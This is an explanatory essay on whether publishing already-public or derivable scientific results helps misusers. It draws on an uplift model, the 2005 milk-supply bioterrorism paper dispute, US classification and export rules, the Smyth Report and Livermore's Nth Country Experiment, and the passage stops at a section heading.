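# Whether publishing known or derivable scientific results helps people misuse them

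## The argument that publishing known science adds no risk

Dual-use research produces results that people can use for good or harm. A paper on how a virus escapes a vaccine, for example, can help people design the next vaccine or make a more dangerous virus. Researchers in biology, nuclear physics, cryptography (the mathematics of secure communication) and artificial intelligence all produce such results, and they have to decide whether to publish them. A common argument for publishing is that the result is already in the literature, or that a competent person could work it out from the literature, so publishing it gives nothing new to someone who wants to misuse it.

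This argument prevailed in a public dispute in 2005. At the government's request, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, an American journal, delayed publishing a paper on how terrorists might attack the country's milk supply, but it later published the paper. Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*, he wrote that anything in the paper important to a terrorist was already available to anyone with web access, and that publication could even help biodefence.

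Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association, a trade body, was unpersuaded. In the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*, he complained that such debates seem to end with someone declaring that "there is nothing new here that terrorists don't already know", when the people to worry about include disturbed individuals and copycats. He also thought the scenario was not new, since government scientists had looked at it in the 1950s and the industry had worked on it with regulators since 2002. But much of that work took place out of public view. Alberts and Detlefsen could both call the danger familiar because they had different people in mind.

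### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. The result is public, or someone could derive it from what is public.
2. The people who would misuse it could get it anyway.
3. Publishing it therefore changes little.
4. Openness has value, so the result should come out.

Testing these steps requires defining some terms. Uplift is how much a particular source of help raises a person's chance of causing a given harm, or reduces the time, skill or money they need to cause it. An article on lock-picking may give a burglar uplift, but he might have learned the same trick from a video. Counterfactual uplift accounts for this by comparing what a person can do with the publication to what the same person could have done if it had never appeared. The baseline is the information, tools and skills that an assessor assumes the person has without the publication.

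A known result, as the term is used here, is one already available in a form that the person in question could find, recognise and understand. A derivable result is one that nobody has yet stated in public but someone could work out from public material, with an amount of effort that an assessor can estimate. The broadest term is information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. His definition does not require the information to be new, so it can cover the publication of known results.

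People who use this argument tend to go straight from "the result is public" to "publishing it changes little", skipping the step "misusers could get it". Being public doesn't guarantee that a particular misuser could get the result, because they may never find it in a library or may not recognise it if they do. Even if they could get it, publication might still make a difference, unless the only thing it could change is whether they have the content.

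The argument needs the line about openness, because the absence of risk is not in itself a reason to publish. The line also has support. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1985 US directive that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and describes a case where secrecy backfired. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. This left few groups able to work on a treatment and made it harder to find out how dangerous the toxin was. When other laboratories eventually received the strain, their findings contradicted the original claims that the toxin was new and that existing antitoxins failed against it.

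### A simple model

The argument depends on three quantities. Let *a* be the chance that a given person already has the result, *d* the chance that the person, if they lack it, would derive it in time to use it, and *g* how much having it would raise their chance of success.

Without the publication, the person ends up with the result with probability *a* + (1 − *a*)*d*. With the publication, and supposing that the person reads and understands it, the probability is 1. The gap between the two is (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*), and closing that gap is worth *g*. So:

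uplift = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)*g*

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a specialist has a 90% chance of having the result (*a* = 0.9) and, failing that, a 50% chance of deriving it (*d* = 0.5). Having it adds two percentage points to the chance of success (*g* = 0.02). The uplift is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one extra success among a thousand such people. An outsider for whom the result is just as useful, but who is less likely to have it (*a* = 0.2) or derive it (*d* = 0.1), gets an uplift of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0144, more than fourteen times as large.

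Publishing a result gives a person no uplift only if they certainly have it already, would certainly derive it, or could do nothing with it. Each of these defences of publication needs its own evidence. A citation to a textbook bears on whether the person already has the result, and a demonstration that a graduate student can reproduce it bears on whether they would derive it. The remark that a recipe is useless without a laboratory bears on whether they could use the result, and it would apply just as well to a brand-new one. In practice, people switch between the three defences, so a decent case for one seems to support a weak case for another.

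*g* also depends on what other information is available. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which a piece is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. A large public literature therefore raises *a* for everything already in it, but it also raises *g* for whatever is still missing. If most of the science behind a dangerous project is in textbooks, that can be a reason to worry about publishing the rest.

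The number of likely misusers matters too. Lewis and colleagues argue that one can share easily rediscovered information widely if the likely misusers are few and highly sophisticated, since they probably have it or will soon find it, but that publicising it can be risky if they are many and unsophisticated, because many of them would never have found it on their own. The formula supports this. With the values above, five specialists give 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 expected extra successes. If the outsiders' *g* is a tenth of the specialists', to allow for their lower skill, each has an uplift of only 0.00144, but five hundred of them give 500 × 0.00144 = 0.72.

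### What is missing from the formula

The most serious omission is that *a*, *d* and *g* tend to move together. People often lack a result because they don't work in the field, and for the same reason they may be unable to use it, particularly where success depends on tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication has the greatest impact among people skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of capability they call the "Goldilocks zone".

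This makes averages misleading. Suppose half of a group certainly has the result and could gain 0.04 from it, while the other half lacks it, would never derive it, and could gain nothing from it. The average *a* is 0.5 and the average *g* is 0.02, so the formula gives 0.01 when applied to the averages, but the true uplift is zero for every member of the group. If instead only the people who lack the result could gain from it, the averages would be the same, but the true average uplift would be 0.02, twice what the formula gives. Whether the "already known" argument holds may depend on which of these groups is closer to reality, and a literature search can't determine that.

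Who benefits also depends on what is published. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that an insight only a handful of scientists could have had will help even very capable people, while ready-made code that exploits a software flaw will help novices. A single AI paper may release an insight, code and a trained model together, each of which helps different people. So even if the insight was already known, the code may not have been.

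Much also depends on the words "in time". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If two companies found them separately, others plausibly can too. The companies also endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This view is very close to the premise that misusers could get the result anyway. Yet the companies restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

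This need not be a contradiction. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to newer standards without the weaknesses in the first half of 2027. For a rival who would need two years to find the same thing, *d* is close to 1 over a decade but close to 0 before that move is complete. The companies did not explain themselves in these terms, but the example shows why "someone will find it eventually" is an incomplete defence of publishing today. The formula also counts only the chance of success, so it gives an uplift of zero for someone certain to derive the result after six months of work, with time to spare, even though the publication saves them those six months.

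Finally, publication can draw attention to a known result. Bostrom thought that an idea already in the public domain could still do further harm. An adversary has to search through countless ways of hurting people to find effective ones, and public discussion can shorten that search. He called this an attention hazard. Someone may have access to a result, as one of ten thousand in a journal they read, and never think of using it.

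### Counterfactual possession, rarity and marginal risk

Bostrom catalogued information hazards without trying to estimate how common or serious they were, or how they compared with the benefits of information. He allowed that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. Later writers tried to make it possible to assess what people would have had anyway.

Shevlane and Dafoe call it counterfactual possession when a would-be attacker would acquire the knowledge even without the publication. The attacker might discover it independently, get it from other attackers, or read it when another researcher publishes it. The formula's *d* covers independent discovery, and one could stretch it to cover sharing among attackers. But Shevlane and Dafoe write that researchers should leave publication by others out of the decision entirely and ask "what decision would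 I want rolled out across the whole field?"

Shevlane and Dafoe would not accept the argument that a laboratory may publish a dangerous result because others will soon publish it anyway. If ten laboratories are close to the same result, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve nothing, and all ten will publish. But a laboratory that holds back alone loses out by staying silent and prevents nothing. Both points seem right, and which one should govern depends on whether the field is small and organised enough for a common rule to have a chance. Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude the argument that a paper adds only an increment to existing literature, which is harder to accept in full. A rule adopted today cannot withdraw what is already in print, so existing literature belongs in the baseline, but a field can still influence what its members publish next year.

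The research organisation Convergence Analysis offers individuals a different rule of thumb, based on two properties of a piece of information. Potency is how much the information could matter, given how many people it may affect, how intensely and for how long. Counterfactual rarity is higher when fewer people already have the information or will soon have it anyway. Under this rule, people can share information freely if its potency is low. If potency and rarity are both high, they should think hard about the hazard and consider limiting the information. If the information is potent but no longer rare, they should put their effort into the other obstacles to harm.

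Nuclear weapons are the standard example of that last case. The knowledge that such a weapon is possible was once rare and extremely potent. It is still potent, but everyone has it, so concealing it would be pointless, and prevention relies on controlling nuclear materials instead. The example is convincing partly because it is so extreme, and very few disputed papers contain information that everyone already has.

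Convergence Analysis counts information as less rare if others will soon publicise it, a consideration that Shevlane and Dafoe exclude. They differ because a single researcher wondering what her own paper will change has to take her colleagues' behaviour as given, while a journal or funder setting a policy does not. The individual's reasoning therefore doesn't by itself justify an institution's policy.

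AI developers met the same problem in the debate over open models, whose weights (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging these models by marginal risk: how much they increase the risk of intentional misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An assessor using their six-step framework identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient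 to show an increase in risk. Because of the same gaps, those studies also cannot show that there was no increase.

Two cases from Kapoor and colleagues show why the argument that "people could already do this" settles so little. Attackers and defenders had long used automated tools to find flaws in software, and Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from open models, as of early 2024, to be low. People had also long used Photoshop to make sexual images of others without their consent, but there the marginal risk was considerable because open models made it take far less skill. Someone could tune a model to depict a specific person and pass it on to people who couldn't edit images themselves.

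Marginal risk has since become a standard idea in the field, at least in principle. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. This test is stricter than asking whether the knowledge is public, since plenty of public knowledge is neither cheap to use nor easy to reach. They also report that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

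### No uplift, little uplift, or uplift worth accepting

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from treating three different claims as one: that publication doesn't help misusers, that it helps them only a little, and that it gives them some help but the benefits outweigh the harm.

The case for releasing Grover, as Shevlane and Dafoe describe it, combined three separate arguments. Grover was a language model that a University of Washington team built to generate fake news, in order to study the threat and help counter it. Defenders of the release argued that malicious actors would easily build their own, that knowledge of the attack helps people prepare defences, and that secrecy makes for poor security. The first argument is about uplift. The second is about benefit, and would hold even if the uplift were large. The third is about whether withholding works at all. Disproving any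 one of them would not disprove the other two.

People also move from one claim to another without changing their conclusion. In 2019 Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of its language model GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later justified the full release of his own team's model by saying that such models did carry dangers, which were a reason for more openness. Both positions are arguable, but the evidence needed for one does not support the other.

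"No uplift" is the boldest claim and the easiest to refute, because it has to hold for every potential misuser. It fails if there is even one plausible person who lacks the result, would not derive it in time and could use it. Alberts came close to this claim in 2005, and Detlefsen's complaint about copycats and disturbed individuals was an attempt to point to such a person. People who make the claim usually have the most capable adversary in mind, such as a foreign state. Shevlane and Dafoe object to this habit and ask people to consider the whole population of wrongdoers.

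It is usually more accurate to say that publishing known science gives little uplift to people who would misuse it than to say that it adds no risk. "Little" is an estimate, and its significance depends on how many people get the uplift and how bad the harm would be. An uplift of 0.001 is negligible if the harm is a stolen bicycle but may be intolerable if the harm is a pandemic. Lewis and colleagues reason this way when they set a higher bar for disclosing work that might point towards a vaccine-resistant smallpox than for disclosing work on a toxin whose worst plausible use is a terrorist attack.

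Tse and colleagues warn that slight increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a substantial one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. With invented figures again, twenty publications that each add 0.001 to someone's chance of success add about 0.02 between them. Each publication raises the baseline for the next, so every author can correctly report only a small increase. Assessing one paper at a time misses this accumulation, which is the best argument for Shevlane and Dafoe's field-wide question.

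Anyone who claims that the benefits outweigh the uplift accepts that there is some uplift, and so needs an estimate of the benefits to compare with it. The marginal-risk framework cannot provide one. Kapoor and colleagues say that it has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks and does not consider the opportunity cost of keeping a model closed.

The counterfactual discount applies to benefits as well as to risks. Convergence Analysis gives the example of hand-washing advice, which is potent but so widely known that repeating it does little good, and providing clean water does more. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise ask whether defenders would have had the knowledge anyway. If a result is so familiar that publishing it gives an attacker nothing, it may give a defender nothing either. Defenders might still benefit if they are worse informed than the attackers, more numerous, or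 in need of a push to act on what they know. But anyone who defends publication on both grounds has to explain why defenders would benefit, and in 2005 the explanation was not obvious. Alberts said that the milk paper contained nothing new of importance to a terrorist and that it could help biodefence, but by Detlefsen's account the dairy industry had already been working on the problem for three years.

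## Checking that a result is already public

Alberts wrote that anything in the milk paper of importance to a terrorist was already on the web. Anyone can check this claim, but finding the paper's topic in an earlier source is not enough to confirm it. The check has to estimate *a*, the term in the uplift formula for the chance that a particular person already has the result. That means looking at the publication, then the literature, then the person.

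Checking that a result is already public begins with listing exactly what the publication states. For example, a paper on hotel key cards might report that a certain type of card has weak encryption, that a named hotel chain uses that type, that the researchers opened real doors in a few minutes, and that two other methods they tried did not work. A textbook may already cover the weak encryption, and a supplier's press release may name the hotel chain. But unless an earlier source also reports the opened doors and the failed methods, those findings are new, and a thief could learn from them that the attack is worth trying and which methods to avoid. An editor who asks only whether weaknesses in key cards are already public would find the textbook and miss the new findings.

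Authors can easily overlook new details that they don't think of as findings. A photograph, or a passing remark that something worked on the first attempt, can be new even when the main conclusion is decades old.

The next step is to search earlier sources for each claim. Unlike a misuser, the person searching has usually read the paper, so they know what words to type and will recognise the answer. A fairer search would start from the misuser's goal, and the searcher would preferably not have seen the paper.

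Even if the search finds every claim, a misuser still has to find those sources, recognise that they are relevant, understand them, and tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones. The textbook on encryption may never mention hotels, so a thief might not see that it is relevant. If he did, he might not follow the mathematics. If he tried internet forums, he might find a dozen methods and not know which one works.

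The chances of clearing these hurdles multiply. Suppose the thief has a 70% chance of clearing each of the four, given that he has cleared the ones before. His chance of getting the result is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. For a professional locksmith with a 95% chance at each, it is about 81%. An editor who considered only one hurdle would think the result easy for both of them to get.

### Why "somewhere in print" is weaker than "known"

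In 1942 the *Chicago Tribune* printed an account of the Battle of Midway from which a careful reader could have deduced that the United States had broken the Japanese naval code. American officials feared that Japan would change the code, but Japan did not notice the article, and the Americans went on reading its messages. Arvin Quist tells this story in *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, part of a guide to US security classification, to explain why officials may keep information classified after an isolated leak. If a government at war missed a story in a major newspaper, it is hard to assume that a lone misuser will find a paragraph in a conference volume.

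According to Quist, the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear secrets, had a policy of not accepting an obscure or poorly documented publication as grounds for releasing data that would confirm it. The department also refused to comment on published statements about classified subjects, since a comment could make a guess more credible.

Cost and language make other sources hard to read or find. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) notes that for a long time only subscribers, or people at subscribing institutions, could easily read scientific journals. Moving the journals online did not at first change this. A National Academies publication from the early 2000s reported that many journals had no electronic version and that American services such as PubMed, an index of medical research, did not cover foreign journals comprehensively.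 A result in one of those journals was public, but an English speaker searching from home was unlikely to find it.

Free journals, preprint servers (sites where researchers post papers before peer review) and machine translation have since lowered these barriers, so an assessor can't reuse a ten-year-old finding that a result is hard to reach. But a scanned report in an unindexed archive is about as hard to find as it ever was.

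Even a source that is easy to find may be wrong. Before the milk paper came out, one of its authors, Lawrence Wein of Stanford University, wrote in the *New York Times* that a terrorist could use a manual circulating on jihadist websites. Two critics, Milton Leitenberg and George Smith, read the manual and found that it covered one essential step only in the most general terms, according to the FAS Project on Government Secrecy (2005). Someone searching the literature would have counted the manual as a public source for the whole task.

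Contradictory accounts cause a similar problem. Someone who finds five descriptions of a method, only one of them correct, has to spend time and money testing them. Quist notes that leaving an adversary unsure whether his information is accurate can be an advantage, and he cites a US appeals court that accepted this reasoning in a 1981 case about a secret intelligence project. A government may therefore have reason to keep a fact secret even after an adversary has published it.

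### Quist's three questions

Like an editor deciding whether to publish, officials who classify information have to decide whether keeping something secret would achieve anything. Quist gives them three questions to answer.

A government can control information if it owns it, has a contract with whoever does, or has a law that applies. It can't control what is already in print or what a passer-by can see. Quist gives the example of a nuclear weapon whose external shape was classified. Crews attached it to an aircraft behind a screen, then took the screen away, and the aircraft taxied off with the weapon in full view. Officials eventually declassified the shape. Several governments can also know something and still keep it from others, as when the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany informally agreed in 1960 to restrict information on using gas centrifuges to separate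 isotopes.

To judge whether adversaries already have a result, a classifier needs to know what has been published, what experts are telling each other before publication, and what adversaries have discovered and kept secret. Quist recommends asking a specialist about unpublished work, because months can pass between a result and its publication, and asking intelligence agencies about secret work. A journal editor can consult a specialist but usually not an intelligence agency. An editor may therefore underestimate what a foreign state knows and overestimate what an amateur knows.

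Quist says it is "usually" a waste to protect what adversaries already know, but he allows for exceptions. Other adversaries may still lack the information. Publishing it may also confirm something they doubted, or connect it to a particular programme and so reveal a use they had missed. In 1945, one condition for including information in the Smyth Report, the US government's public account of the atomic bomb project, was that competent scientists already generally knew it. That is a stricter test than finding an earlier publication.

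**Could adversaries readily get the result by their own efforts?** This means by calculation, minor experiments, piecing together public fragments or taking a product apart, rather than by spying. "Readily" means with no more than about a person-year of work. If they could, Quist says, classification may not be worthwhile, because it may slow a country's own research more than it slows its rivals.

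That is a judgement about costs, and the rivals could still benefit. The threshold also suits the adversaries Quist had in mind, mostly foreign states. A weapons programme can easily spare a person-year, but needing one could be enough to stop a disturbed individual with a job and no training. Anyone who uses the third question for a journal's decision has to reset the threshold for the person they are worried about.

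### The dispute over the milk paper

According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Wein discussed the work in autumn 2004, before he and his co-author, Yifan Liu, published their paper. He spoke with officials from the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Health and Human Services, and with the dairy industry. A health department official then asked to see the paper. Wein sent it and heard nothing back. He told the Los Angeles Times that he took the silence to mean that officials thought everything in it was already public and easy to find.

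The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted the paper and gave reporters a proof under embargo. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the health department, then wrote to the academy, calling the paper a "road map for terrorists" and objecting that it gave too much detail about potentially vulnerable parts of the milk supply. On 27 May 2005, three days before planned publication, the journal took the paper off the schedule. ScienceNow's *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper* called the request unprecedented.

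Representatives of the academy and the government met to discuss the objections. According to the National Academies' 2017 account, the academy's council then chose to publish the paper as originally accepted, with a commentary by Alberts. It appeared on 28 June. The health department still disagreed but could not stop publication, because the data were not classified. The government had failed Quist's first question and could only try to persuade the academy on the other two.

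Alberts gave several reasons for publishing besides his claim about the web. He said a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about one especially sensitive quantity. He also argued that other scientists needed to see the work to correct it and build on it. Many of the government's food protection guidelines were voluntary, so he thought alerting the public and the states could improve compliance. The academy had also learned from talks with the government that safety improvements since 2001 might have made the country safer than the paper estimated.

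Only the claim about the web concerns whether the information was already public. A web search can test the first part of that claim, that the information was available, but not the second, that whatever remained was unimportant to a terrorist. Something must have remained, because the journal publishes original research and had accepted the paper as such. The new part was Wein and Liu's analysis. Alberts may have been right that this analysis would not help an attacker, but that is a judgement about what attackers need.

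The health department's reply addressed this gap. *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005) quotes the department's spokesman, Marc Wolfson, as saying that the danger could come from the information "being packaged the way it was". Alberts could not easily dismiss this argument, because he had defended openness on the ground that "science advances through the combination of knowledge in unexpected ways". Critics raised similar objections to *The Progressive* magazine's 1979 article on the hydrogen bomb and a 2018 paper on making horsepox virus. But Wolfson said only that there was "a possibility" of consequences, which is true of a great many papers.

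Leitenberg and Smith instead criticized the paper as far too alarming, and thought Wein might have overstated the consequences of his scenario by a factor of a billion. If they were right, the paper's errors would have made it a poor guide for a terrorist, regardless of what was already on the web. The *New York Times* declined their rebuttal because it did not publish rebuttals on its opinion page. Alberts expected open debate to make the analysis more reliable over time, and in scientific journals it may well do so. But a would-be misuser who read only the newspaper would have seen the alarming version without the rebuttal.

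The *Proceedings* had given the milk paper a special security review, as it and many other journals had promised in a joint statement in 2003. The editors who signed it agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish, though they wrote that "we cannot capture it with lists or definitions". *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) quotes the security analyst Elisa Harris, who said the dispute showed that the statement was not enough and that journals needed real guidelines. Alberts suggested that a new federal advisory board on biosecurity use the milk paper as a case study.

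Twenty years later, editors were still deciding case by case. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Valda Vinson of the journal *Science* said that editors usually consult several experts in borderline cases, and that journals "don't really have a good general solution".

### What the law treats as published

Authors can also point to the law, since US rules exempt a great deal of published science from control. The policy behind these exemptions is NSDD-189, the Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which Lewis and colleagues cite in support of openness. It covers federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. If national security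 required control over such research, agencies were to classify it and, where appropriate, to decide this before awarding a grant. They could impose no other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole.

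The directive described the Eastern Bloc's acquisition of American technology as a significant threat, and university and federal laboratory research as a "small but significant" target of Eastern Bloc intelligence gathering. It relied on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, which had found that open scientific communication contributed little to technology transfer compared with other routes. The directive also warned that the problem could grow. The administration accepted some leakage because it thought that American science, and with it American security, depended on the free exchange of ideas.

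Corson's panel also described a grey area of research that was neither clearly open nor clearly secret and might need some restriction, such as voluntary withholding by the researcher. The directive has no such category. Michael Imperiale and David Relman, in a paper for the National Academies' 2017 study, argued that some biology belongs in this grey area.

A commission at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, defended the policy of openness in June 2005, the month the milk paper appeared. The commission wrote that the policy "does not assert that the open dissemination of unclassified research is without risk", as the FAS Project on Government Secrecy reported. Its members thought openness was important enough to justify the risk that adversaries would benefit too.

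The Export Administration Regulations, which govern the export of many civilian goods, software and technical information with possible military uses, do not apply to most unclassified information that counts as "published". The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Published*, defines this as information available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. Information qualifies if it is available in libraries, at open conferences, through subscriptions that anyone can buy or on public websites. A manuscript sent to a journal's editors or reviewers also qualifies if the author intends it to become public on acceptance, even if no one else outside the laboratory has seen it.

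The definition has exceptions. Some encryption software remains controlled after publication unless it meets further conditions. Certain computer files for making firearms also remain controlled after someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. Regulators evidently thought there was still reason to control the gun files once they were public. Other laws have their own rules for public information. California's law on frontier AI models, for example, excludes some publicly accessible information from its definition of catastrophic risk.

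Whether a file posted online is legally public can depend on which of two sets of American export rules covers it, although the same file is available to download either way. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items, exempt information that has reached the public domain through one of eight routes, such as libraries and newsstands. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that posting something on the internet without government approval did not by itself put it in the public domain, as the National Academies explain.

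The Bureau of Industry and Security has a separate exclusion for fundamental research. *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts results that researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. A laboratory that restricts a result because it considers it too dangerous can therefore bring that result under the regulations, even though the same result would stay outside them if the laboratory planned to publish it in full.

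Excluding publicly released research from export controls makes sense as a way to protect open science without asking officials to judge every paper. The lawyers Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin told the National Academies' study that a researcher's decision to release unrestricted and unclassified work can remove these controls whatever the work contains. An author who cites the exclusion has therefore shown that the export regulations don't apply, but would still need evidence that a misuser already had the result.

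## Checking that a result could be derived from what is public

Even if a search shows that part of a paper is new, its authors can still say that any competent person could have worked it out. In the uplift formula, this is a claim about *d*, the chance that someone without the result would derive it in time to use it. Most scientific results can be derived from public material with enough work, so it matters how much work is needed and who would have to do it. People often overlook this and treat derivability as a yes-or-no property.

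Suppose the researchers who studied the hotel key cards say that the flaw follows from the textbook on encryption. With that textbook and a card reader, a doctoral student in cryptography might find the flaw in two weeks. A retired engineer with the same textbook might take six months, mostly to learn the mathematics. A burglar who left school at sixteen might need years, and would probably choose an easier way to break in. Anyone estimating the effort needed to derive a result has to specify who would be doing it, and include their equipment, training and failed attempts as well as the method that finally worked.

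The two-week figure for the student also assumes that someone has told her the cards have a flaw. Otherwise she has to think of studying key cards herself, and after ten days without success she can't tell whether the problem is hard or has no solution. Authors who ask whether someone else could have derived their result tend to imagine someone who already knows what question to ask, because they can't easily forget the question themselves.

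Someone who derives a result from public information still has to find out whether it is right. A mathematician can check a proof on paper. But when a result concerns how a living thing or a new material behaves, reasoning gives only a prediction, and somebody has to run an experiment to test it. The experiment may take far more resources than the reasoning did.

### The rules for the Smyth Report

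The US government had to estimate how much effort it would take to derive results independently in 1945, when it prepared a public account of the atomic bomb project. The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote it, and the War Department released it within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. Officials expected intense curiosity. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an official US history, they thought that releasing selected information would make it easier to keep the rest secret.

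Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, drew up rules for what the report could include. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, gives three categories, each with two alternatives:

1. The information was important to a reasonable understanding of the whole project, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
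2. Competent scientists generally knew it already, or they could deduce or guess it from what was known, combined with the knowledge that the project had succeeded overall.
3. It had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or a small group of competent scientists could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory in a year or less.

The rules set the small group at 15 people, at most five of them senior. The report left out the construction of a bomb.

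Quist says that information had to meet at least one requirement in each category, but the text he quotes joins the second and third categories with "or", which would make the rules less strict. If Quist is right, a fact that a college laboratory could discover in a year also had to be one that competent scientists knew or could deduce. If the "or" is taken literally, it was enough that the laboratory could discover the fact in that time. The historian Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, seems to take it literally, since he summarises the rules as admitting anything already known, pretty obvious or without real bearing on making bombs.

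Fifteen people working for a year is much more effort than the one person-year that Quist's own test allows. Both allowances suit a foreign government far better than a lone misuser.

Wellerstein also found that officials were still editing the rules at the end of July 1945, when they changed "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced". He calls such changes very slight, but this one makes a large difference in the uplift formula. If someone can deduce a result, *d* is above zero, but publication is nearly harmless only if *d* is close to 1, meaning that someone will surely deduce it. Authors who defend a paper as derivable often show only that someone could deduce the result, then conclude that publishing it is nearly harmless.

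In practice the rules allowed basic physics to be published and withheld most of the engineering. Wellerstein describes a chapter on one way of separating uranium isotopes that explains the principle and gives some simple calculations but barely covers the practical problems. An untrained reader would not notice the gaps. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth’s Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, says that countries interested in nuclear weapons found the report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves.

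Spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki weapon. According to von Hippel, Soviet designers tested that design before any of their own because they feared execution if the first test failed. Even people who can derive an answer may badly want one they know works, so a proven result can still be valuable to them.

A group of physicists at the University of Pennsylvania unintentionally tested the rules. They had worked on radar and sonar during the war but not on the bomb, and they held seminars to understand the physics behind the Smyth Report. According to a letter in the Princeton Alumni Weekly from one member's son, they submitted a book based on their notes in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and the physicists agreed to drop one topic, then among the bomb project's most sensitive secrets. Outsiders had apparently made at least some progress on that topic within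 about a year of the report, but officials still preferred to keep it out of print.

That was consistent with the policy they had adopted by then. In November 1945 a committee under Tolman proposed criteria for releasing the project's other information. According to a 1950 account by Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who later reviewed documents for release, it counted in favour of releasing something if scientists could readily obtain it "by theory or minor experimentation", but reviewers were to weigh this against any harm to the country's military or international position. Quist reports that the committee also considered releasing information because it could not be kept secret, but decided that this was not a proper criterion.

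Manley pointed out that reviewers making this kind of estimate often had to assume that another country would work along much the same lines as the United States, an assumption he thought was hard to prove or disprove. A country that took a different route might never need the fact in question, or might find it sooner.

### The Nth Country Experiment

Most estimates of how hard a result is to derive from public sources are guesses, but in 1964 Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, tried to measure the difficulty by asking young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources (National Security Archive, 2025). Livermore called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country that might acquire the bomb.

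The laboratory chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965. They had access to unclassified computing and technical support. A committee monitored the work but communicated with them only in writing, because a weapons designer's raised eyebrow might have told them whether their approach was right. The managers evidently thought a very small hint could save a lot of work.

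Livermore had planned for the project to last one year, the length of the first two appointments, but it ran from spring 1964 to spring 1967. It took about three person-years of work, since the physicists worked on it part-time. Livermore concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon. The State Department called the design "workable" in a notice.

James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the final report, did not think that any three physicists could have done it. The three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of literature that the wartime scientists at Los Alamos lacked. But a determined government might have been quicker, because the three chose a design that interested them over one they could have finished sooner.

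Nobody built the weapon, and a design is only part of what a country needs. The National Security Archive considers access to fissile material the most significant barrier. The project's report estimated that the plants to produce it would cost about $60 million in 1960s money and need several hundred people to run them. Dobson and Selden also didn't know whether their design would work until after their final briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them it would have worked. A real Nth country would have had no such expert to ask, so it would have had to trust its calculations or carry out a test.

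Three person-years is well below the fifteen in the Smyth rules, though by the 1960s there was much more literature to work from. The design would have been a candidate for release if derivability settled the matter, but the government allowed the briefers to treat only two facts as unclassified: that the physicists had used public sources and that they had succeeded. In the versions released since, Department of Energy reviewers have blacked out even the list of public sources. The law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them, so the reviewers may have had little choice. But hiding the list also makes sense if picking the right publications out of a large literature was a good part of the work.

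### What it is worth to know that something works

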